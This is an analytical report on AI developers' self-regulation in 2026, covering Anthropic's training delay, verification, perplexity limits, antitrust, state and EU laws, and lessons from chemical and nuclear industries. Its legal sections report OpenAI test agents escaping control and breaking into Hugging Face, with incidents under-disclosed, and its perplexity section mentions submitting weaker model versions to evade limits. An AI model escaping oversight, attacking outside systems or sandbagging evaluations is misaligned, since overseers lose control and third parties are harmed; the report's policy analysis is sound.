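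Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the study that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. Anthropic had not announced this, but McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Even if Cotra is right, crossing the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop, because the framework's pause pledge depends on how close and how careful the company's rivals are.

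### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

Amodei announced a delay on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he repeated that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also outlined possible legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

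Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

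Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also lists pausing model launches among the voluntary practices that Amodei described. Roger Dearnaley, a reader on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which he considered another sacrifice. The reassignments could outlast the delay, because researchers who have changed teams do not automatically go back when training starts.

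Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

A fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. Suppose each model takes six weeks to develop, and work on it cannot start until the previous model is available to help. A two-week wait would lengthen the cycle to eight weeks and reduce the number of new models by a quarter. If AI cut development time to two weeks, the same wait would halve the number of new models. However fast development became, Anthropic could not produce more than 26 generations a year. The real effect today is probably much smaller than a quarter, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Anthropic also decides which models advance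 the frontier.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index, about seven weeks, but it is only about 6% to 12% of the one or two years that he had said could greatly reduce the danger. If METR's estimate is right, the delay does little to offset Anthropic's acceleration. Even if all progress at the company stopped for six weeks, working at 1.9 times the old pace for the rest of the year would still produce about 1.7 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The delay applies only to pre-training, so some progress will continue during those weeks.

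Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus as promising a slowdown only if the whole industry joined in, but a month later Anthropic delayed a model on its own.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, from $91.88 to $106.45. If investors had expected the delay to do serious commercial damage, the shares should have fallen. The rise does not prove that investors like safety delays, because the rest of the market may have risen too, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, when large movements are common.

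The rise also makes the announcement less convincing as a costly signal. If investors reward the announcement of a delay, a careless company has a reason to announce one too, and perhaps to exaggerate it. Outsiders can then rely on the announcement only to the extent that they can check that the delay is real.

### Whether outsiders can verify a slowdown

Another reader raised this problem in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), where Dearnaley had also commented. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training several models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway, in which case the "delay" would be an ordinary gap between training runs.

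METR's study gives this suspicion some support. It identified three unreleased Anthropic models, one that finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Anthropic therefore had recent models to work on in November and could use its computing power productively without starting to train another. But the finding is also consistent with a real delay, because a company finishing models that quickly might well have planned to start the next one in November.

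To verify the delay, an outsider would need to know whether the training run has started, whether it would have started earlier without the new safety standard, and what the chips are doing in the meantime. Anyone who can see the company's computing records can check the first fairly easily. The second is harder to check because those records show only what happened. The best evidence would be plans and budgets that were written before the decision and gave a November start date.

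The third question matters because idle chips are expensive, so a developer that postpones pre-training will normally use them for something else, such as reinforcement learning or serving customers. Reinforcement learning could improve its existing models, so the company might slow one kind of progress while speeding up another. Measuring a data centre's electricity use from outside would reveal little about which work the chips are doing, since they use power for all of it.

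METR's embedded team at Anthropic is well placed to answer all three questions. It can find out when training was due to begin without knowing a model's architecture, and it can publish findings about the company's practices. The objection that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay is therefore too strong, although the public still depends on METR to investigate and report. At OpenAI, METR has agreed to assess misbehaviour in a single training run, which would reveal little about the company's overall pace.

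Employees are another safeguard. A third LessWrong commenter, Jacob Young, thought someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic claimed to be pausing while it raced ahead. This is plausible for an outright lie, because many engineers would know about it and all of them would have to keep quiet. Whistleblowing is less likely to expose an exaggeration, such as describing a two-week gap as six weeks, because few employees may know the original plan.

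### Perplexity as a common measure

An agreement on pace would also need a measure of progress that works for every company. Computing power, the obvious thing to limit, would not have reflected Anthropic's acceleration, which METR found happened without faster growth in training compute. A common limit on capability could instead rely partly on a measure of the models themselves, such as perplexity. OpenAI has published data on how the perplexity of its models has changed over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign.

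Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a lower perplexity of about 2.5. Perplexity changes fairly smoothly as pre-training improves a model, so it can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

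Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexity scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose a second company's model assigns the same passage the same probability as the first model did, 1/64, but its software splits the passage into six tokens instead of three. Its perplexity is then the sixth root of 64, which is 2. The second model looks twice as good, although both predicted the text equally well.

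Evaluators can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. A probability of 1/64 is six bits (2⁶ is 64), so if the passage has 12 characters, both models score half a bit per character. The companies would still have to agree on which texts to use and keep them secret, because a model trained on a passage will predict it unusually well.

Perplexity also misses some gains in capability, and this is harder to correct. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking while its predictions of ordinary text stay the same or even get worse. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore restrain pre-training, which Anthropic has delayed, but not the kind of training that OpenAI paused in the summer and autumn. A limit also gives companies a reason to make their models look less capable. They could easily do so by submitting an earlier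 version of a model or adjusting it to be less confident, so an independent body would have to choose the version and run the test. Perplexity would work better as one measure among several, alongside tests of longer tasks and dangerous skills.

### Rivals' releases and antitrust law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose leaders supported pacing, each released at least two more models between Amodei's first essay and the end of November. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the White House accord, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed its agreements with assessors.

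No company broke a promise by making these releases, since Amodei's definition of pacing allows a company to release models that it has taken the time to make safe. Even a company that had slowed its research would keep releasing models for a while, because it would still have some in preparation. Release dates in the autumn of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether companies had begun to slow their research, and the models that appear in the spring of 2027 will be better evidence.

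Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. If the leading developers agreed not to release new models for six months, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to restrict supply and keep prices up.

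A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not justify their rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be relying on much the same argument.

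Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. Courts tend to weigh the benefits of shared technical standards against the harm to competition, so the companies could more easily defend a common set of safety tests than a common delay. They can generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. Each can also make its own decision and announce it, as Anthropic did in November, as long as it has not secretly agreed on the decision with its rivals. Legal caution may help explain why the companies have exchanged public promises instead of signing a contract, but reluctance to slow down may also be a reason.

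### China and the American government

The government could remove much of the legal risk, for instance by passing an exemption or imposing the limits itself. But Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. An agreement to slow down would need help from an administration that opposes slowing down. The administration has been more willing to support measures that do not affect the pace of development, such as the accord and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

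The usual argument against slowing is that China would catch up. Amodei said the American lead was rarely more than six to 12 months, and Epoch AI puts the average at seven. If every American developer waited six weeks while Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Anthropic's delay alone would use up less, since other American companies are still training. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk, would probably use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down or export controls held them back.

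Amodei's answer is to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. These aims are hard to combine, because a Chinese developer would have reason to suspect an agreement that left its American rivals permanently ahead. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described his September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". No Chinese company signed the White House accord.

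The delay may help protect the American lead, because Anthropic is using the time mainly to make its weights harder to steal. Someone who steals a model gets the result of years of work at once, so six weeks spent preventing theft could preserve more of the lead than they lose. Dearnaley suggested that American companies had also made it harder for Chinese developers to distil their models (train new models on the answers of existing ones), and that the American companies were therefore less worried about Chinese developers catching up. He offered no evidence for this, and GLM-5.3's reported hacking ability suggests that the worry is still reasonable.

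### Whether rivals have reason to cooperate

Of Askell and colleagues' five conditions, the companies have made the most progress on trust. Before September, a developer could learn about its rivals' safeguards mainly from what they chose to publish. METR can now see much of what happens inside Anthropic, and it has some access to OpenAI. But the two companies have given METR such different terms that a reassuring report about one would not be comparable with one about the other.

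Being the only careful company also seems to do less commercial harm than many people had feared. OpenAI's revenue grew through its pauses, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay. But both companies held back only for weeks, so it is still unclear what would happen if one of them stopped for a year.

The temptation to exploit a rival's restraint is probably growing. If AI has doubled the pace of research, a developer that keeps working while its rival waits six weeks makes as much progress as it once would have in 12. The gain would be even larger if a few weeks' lead allowed a company to build an AI system that improved itself with little human help. Embedded evaluators can reveal that a company has gone ahead, but they do not reduce the temptation, because the company keeps whatever it has gained.

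The companies' leaders largely agree in public on the other two conditions. They say that everyone would be safer at a slower pace and that unchecked racing could be disastrous. The attack on Hugging Face gave them a common example, and California has since sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in that and dozens of other incidents. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that a shared fear of disaster is not enough if each company expects the others to keep racing.

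Their more hopeful prediction, that rivals slow down when one company credibly does, has been only partly tested. Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators the same day, which fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, but OpenAI delivered a weaker version two months later. OpenAI's training pauses began before the September essay or followed its own security failures, so they were not a response to Anthropic's restraint. If the prediction is right, OpenAI and Google should take longer over their next models now that Anthropic has delayed its own.

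Amodei himself does not rely on that. In the second essay, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which Mowshowitz considered conclusive. A legal limit would reduce a developer's gain from going ahead while others wait, which neither embedded evaluators nor a voluntary delay can do.

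## State and EU rules that make company promises binding

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to adopt safety frameworks or take similar precautions. A company that breaks a promise in its framework can therefore face a fine as well as bad publicity. But companies still write most of these promises themselves and can usually change them.

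### What the laws require

California's SB 53, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, replaced a stricter bill. In 2024, Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, which sought to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, and asked a group of experts to advise on an alternative. SB 53 puts their recommendations into effect with a "very light-touch approach", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature.

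New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and reduce the fines. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes this as the general pattern in the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

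The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which asks for a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show compliance in another way.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
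|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same companies as in California | Signatories with a model posing systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | The framework, and a report with each new model | The framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries where needed to manage risk; fuller documents go to the European Commission |
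| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new state office overseeing developers | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

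California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses some of the disputes of 2025 by requiring a large developer to publish a report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. If the law had applied in July 2025 and Grok 4 had used enough computing power to qualify as a frontier model, xAI would have broken it by launching the model without a system card. OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-4.1 simply by saying it was not a frontier model, because the law defines frontier models by computing power.

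However, giving outsiders a model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company could use this exception to argue that an experimental release, such as Google's first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, needs no report. The argument would be weak if the public were already using the model for ordinary work, but stronger for early access like the kind Anthropic's partners had to Mythos Preview.

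### What the company still decides

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and risks from using models internally. The law does not specify how dangerous a model must be to reach a threshold, which tests a company should run or how well its safeguards should work.

Some company promises are hard to enforce because they are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so an attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had crossed one.

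A company can also rewrite its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require the justification to be good. Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter in this respect, because the company had to publish any change before it took effect.

Anthropic keeps its legal duties separate from its more ambitious promises. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Anthropic, the framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and how it secures model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy".

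Gallagher writes that the compliance framework sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Mowshowitz takes the two documents as evidence that a company will submit one framework for the law and keep another "for real".

The separation mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic made its pause pledge conditional on its rivals. The pledge was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could weaken it without changing its legal framework. The company had praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is true of commitments in the legal framework, but a company can still weaken or abandon them if it publishes a justification.

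Keeping two documents is defensible, because a law that fines a company for missing its own targets but sets no minimum standard gives the company a reason to set easy ones. If California had insisted on a single document, Anthropic might have deleted its more ambitious promises.

Minimum standards would reduce this problem, although someone would have to write and update them. Gallagher points to a proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. The government would decide what results it wanted, and competing licensed private bodies would work out how to test for them. Developers would no longer write their own standards, but the government would have to stop the private bodies from competing for customers by being lenient.

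### Incidents and fines

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

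OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and they probably did far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under a clause about models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier.

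The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it probably does not cover the outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

The maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose that a company gains G by breaking a rule, and that a court will fine it F for each of n violations with probability q. The fine discourages the company only if

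qnF > G.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to deter a company that would gain $100 million by launching a week early, even if it is certain to be caught, unless a court finds more than 100 violations. The EU's limit is much higher, at 3% of yearly revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, while SB 53 gives California no power to block a release.

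### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, could act on some broken promises without a new law because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It has often used Section 5 against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

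To use the rule against an AI developer, the FTC would need to show that the company falsely claimed to follow a safety practice and that the claim mattered to customers. Showing that it mattered could be difficult, given how quickly Anthropic's revenue grew after it weakened its pause pledge. A promise that a company openly withdraws is also harder to challenge than one it secretly breaks.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. A first case against an AI developer might therefore cost the developer little but make later breaches very expensive.

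On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Such an investigation can end without charges.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

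Part of the case resembles the deception argument available to the FTC. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

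OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major developer had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers' incidents could help OpenAI argue that the problem is hard to avoid, but they are not a defense against the charge that it misled people about its testing.

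California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that are older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices in general, so a court can treat a breach of another law as a breach of this one. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. That would total only $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but far more if it counted every misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could affect the company much more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

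A few days earlier, four advocacy groups brought a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies cannot reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. The law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, which may be harder for advocacy groups than for a company whose systems an AI agent has attacked.

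The complaint relies heavily on executives' warnings, including a passage from Anthropic's prospectus about harm too large for the insurance industry to cover. If such statements help plaintiffs win, companies may become less willing to speak openly about danger. But a company that conceals a known danger also takes a legal risk.

### Whether law has changed a release

SB 53 has affected what companies publish, as xAI's rewritten framework shows. There is much less evidence that the new framework laws have changed which models companies release or when. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its own policy did not require it to, and OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet its own standard.

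Whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex is disputed. If the requirement is part of the framework OpenAI must follow under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court to decide what it means. But Bonta's lawsuit centres on the Hugging Face attack, and a ruling after GPT-5.3-Codex's launch would come too late to affect its release.

Governments have changed release decisions by using other powers, which let them act before or during a release instead of waiting to punish a broken promise. Google postponed Bard's EU launch in June 2023 because Ireland's data protection regulator had not received enough information about it, and launched it there a month later. American export restrictions interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in 2026.

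### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would give the government this kind of power over frontier models. Lotz lists its five principles, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes them in more detail:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would assess risks before training a new model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
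- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed independent organisations would examine models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous.
- **Embedded evaluators:** companies would have to let them check compliance with the rules.
- **Limits on self-improvement:** a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
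- **Pacing:** the law would limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or ban training and deployment above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the ban, with a regulator setting the levels.

The wait would be much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. If every new generation of models triggered it, a company could produce only about four to six generations a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's rule. The regulator could also extend the wait. Its effect would depend largely on who decided whether a model was strong enough to trigger it.

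Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would choose the auditors and decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily manipulate. The power to ban a release would help, because a company could not meet its obligations just by filing a document.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want flexible limits on how far AI can surpass people, and they want companies to prove they can manage the risks at one level before moving to the next. According to UA.News, they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

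### The dispute over state laws

Congress could override, or preempt, state AI laws. Supporters argue that a single national law would spare companies from having to follow different rules in each state. In March 2026, the White House recommended preemption but, according to Gallagher, did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Enacting that recommendation would remove SB 53's duties without replacing them.

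In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed an attempt to add preemption to a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A federal law could become outdated, and if states could not act, developers would have to wait for Congress to correct it.

Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz agrees, although he would accept national rules that override state ones on matters such as deepfakes and child safety.

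Under Anthropic's published proposal, Congress could override state laws on catastrophic risk only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the strongest measures Anthropic recommends, and only on specific subjects such as testing and the licensing of evaluators. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, and one of the company's top lobbyists promised to revise the bill's treatment of state laws, according to UA.News, which cites Semafor. The promise suggests that the draft either went further than Anthropic's public position or was unclear enough for critics to read it that way.

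### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture.

SB 53 offers only limited support for the charge that large AI developers back regulation to keep out competitors. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" (Anthropic). The law therefore required little change from Anthropic and put more pressure on rivals that disclosed less. But companies with yearly revenue of $500 million or less do not have to publish a framework, so the law does little to keep new competitors out. Its penalties are weak and companies write their own standards, which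 suggests a different danger, that large developers will accept regulation as long as it demands little of them.

Amodei's newer proposals would require much more of developers. A long wait before using new models for research would slow Anthropic's work considerably, because its researchers already rely heavily on AI. Audits and embedded evaluators could still favour large companies. If they cost $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on them, while Anthropic would spend about 0.02% at its October run rate. Exemptions for smaller companies would reduce this advantage, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

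According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok responded to the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors. The debate over AI, by contrast, is public, and much of the public distrusts the industry. Anthropic was promoting the leaked draft in Congress before the public could read it, which complicates his argument. But once the draft became public, criticism led the company to promise changes.

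## Responsible Care and INPO: self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

American chemical companies and nuclear plant operators both began to regulate themselves after a disaster, and researchers have had decades to study the results. The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The chemical industry started its programme, Responsible Care, after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Responsible Care does not seem to have reduced its members' pollution, though it may have reduced accidents. INPO has a much better reputation.

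### Responsible Care's codes

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body that came to have about 180 members, launched Responsible Care and required every member to join.

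Members adopted six Responsible Care codes with over 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying by how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the trade association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks have much the same design.

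King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

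Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. The yearly difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation, but statistically significant until King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That method uses only the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

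The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but this doesn't prove that Responsible Care worked. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by directing public pressure at the companies outside it.

### Dirtier plants, fewer accidents

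Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so it is hard to compare members with non-members. If those that found it hardest to reduce pollution were the most likely to join, the programme would appear less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain how they dealt with this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study. If local pressure on a New Jersey plant leads its owner, Dow Chemical, to join, Dow's Louisiana plant also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme is closer to an experiment, as long as what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't also help it reduce pollution in Louisiana.

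In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of cuts.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for accidents. Their 2013 paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%. It counted only accidents that killed someone or hospitalized at least three people.

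The size of this effect is very uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The large reduction depends on a statistical model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year outside the programme. The result was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 instead of 2.99.

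If both results are right, the likely reason is that preventing accidents saves companies money. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can often prevent one by focusing more on safety. Reducing pollution usually requires new equipment, and many of the pollutants were unregulated, so a company gained little by cutting them. Two of the AI cases fit this pattern. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults would have bothered paying customers, while xAI was slow to restrict Grok's images, which mostly harmed other people.

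The chemical industry eventually accepted outside checks. In 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported that Responsible Care had answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the two studies give reason to doubt that audits of AI developers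 would make much difference on their own.

Responsible Care did apparently protect the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one firm's accident harmed other chemical firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. This is worrying if members had not become cleaner, because fear of shared damage was their main reason to improve. A trade association can reduce that damage by improving the industry's image without changing how its members operate. AI safety frameworks could have the same effect if they reassure the public more than they restrain developers.

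### How INPO works

According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives of American utilities set up INPO in 1979, before the presidential commission on Three Mile Island published its final report. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member.

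INPO monitors each plant's operating data and regularly sends a team to inspect the plant. The teams include experienced staff from other plants, who know where problems are likely to be and how an operator might hide them. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

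INPO inspects each plant and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. It shows the ratings to the chief executives of all the utilities at a private yearly meeting, so an executive whose plant is badly run is embarrassed in front of the people best able to judge it. Responsible Care also relied on peer pressure between chief executives, but they compared reports that companies had written about themselves.

A poor record can also cost an operator money. Insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The nuclear power blogger Jack Devanney writes that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. The operators also insure each other under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident costs more than the plant's private insurance covers, all the other operators must contribute. Aashish Reddy explains in an essay on AI liability that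 this gives each operator a stake in how safely the others run their plants.

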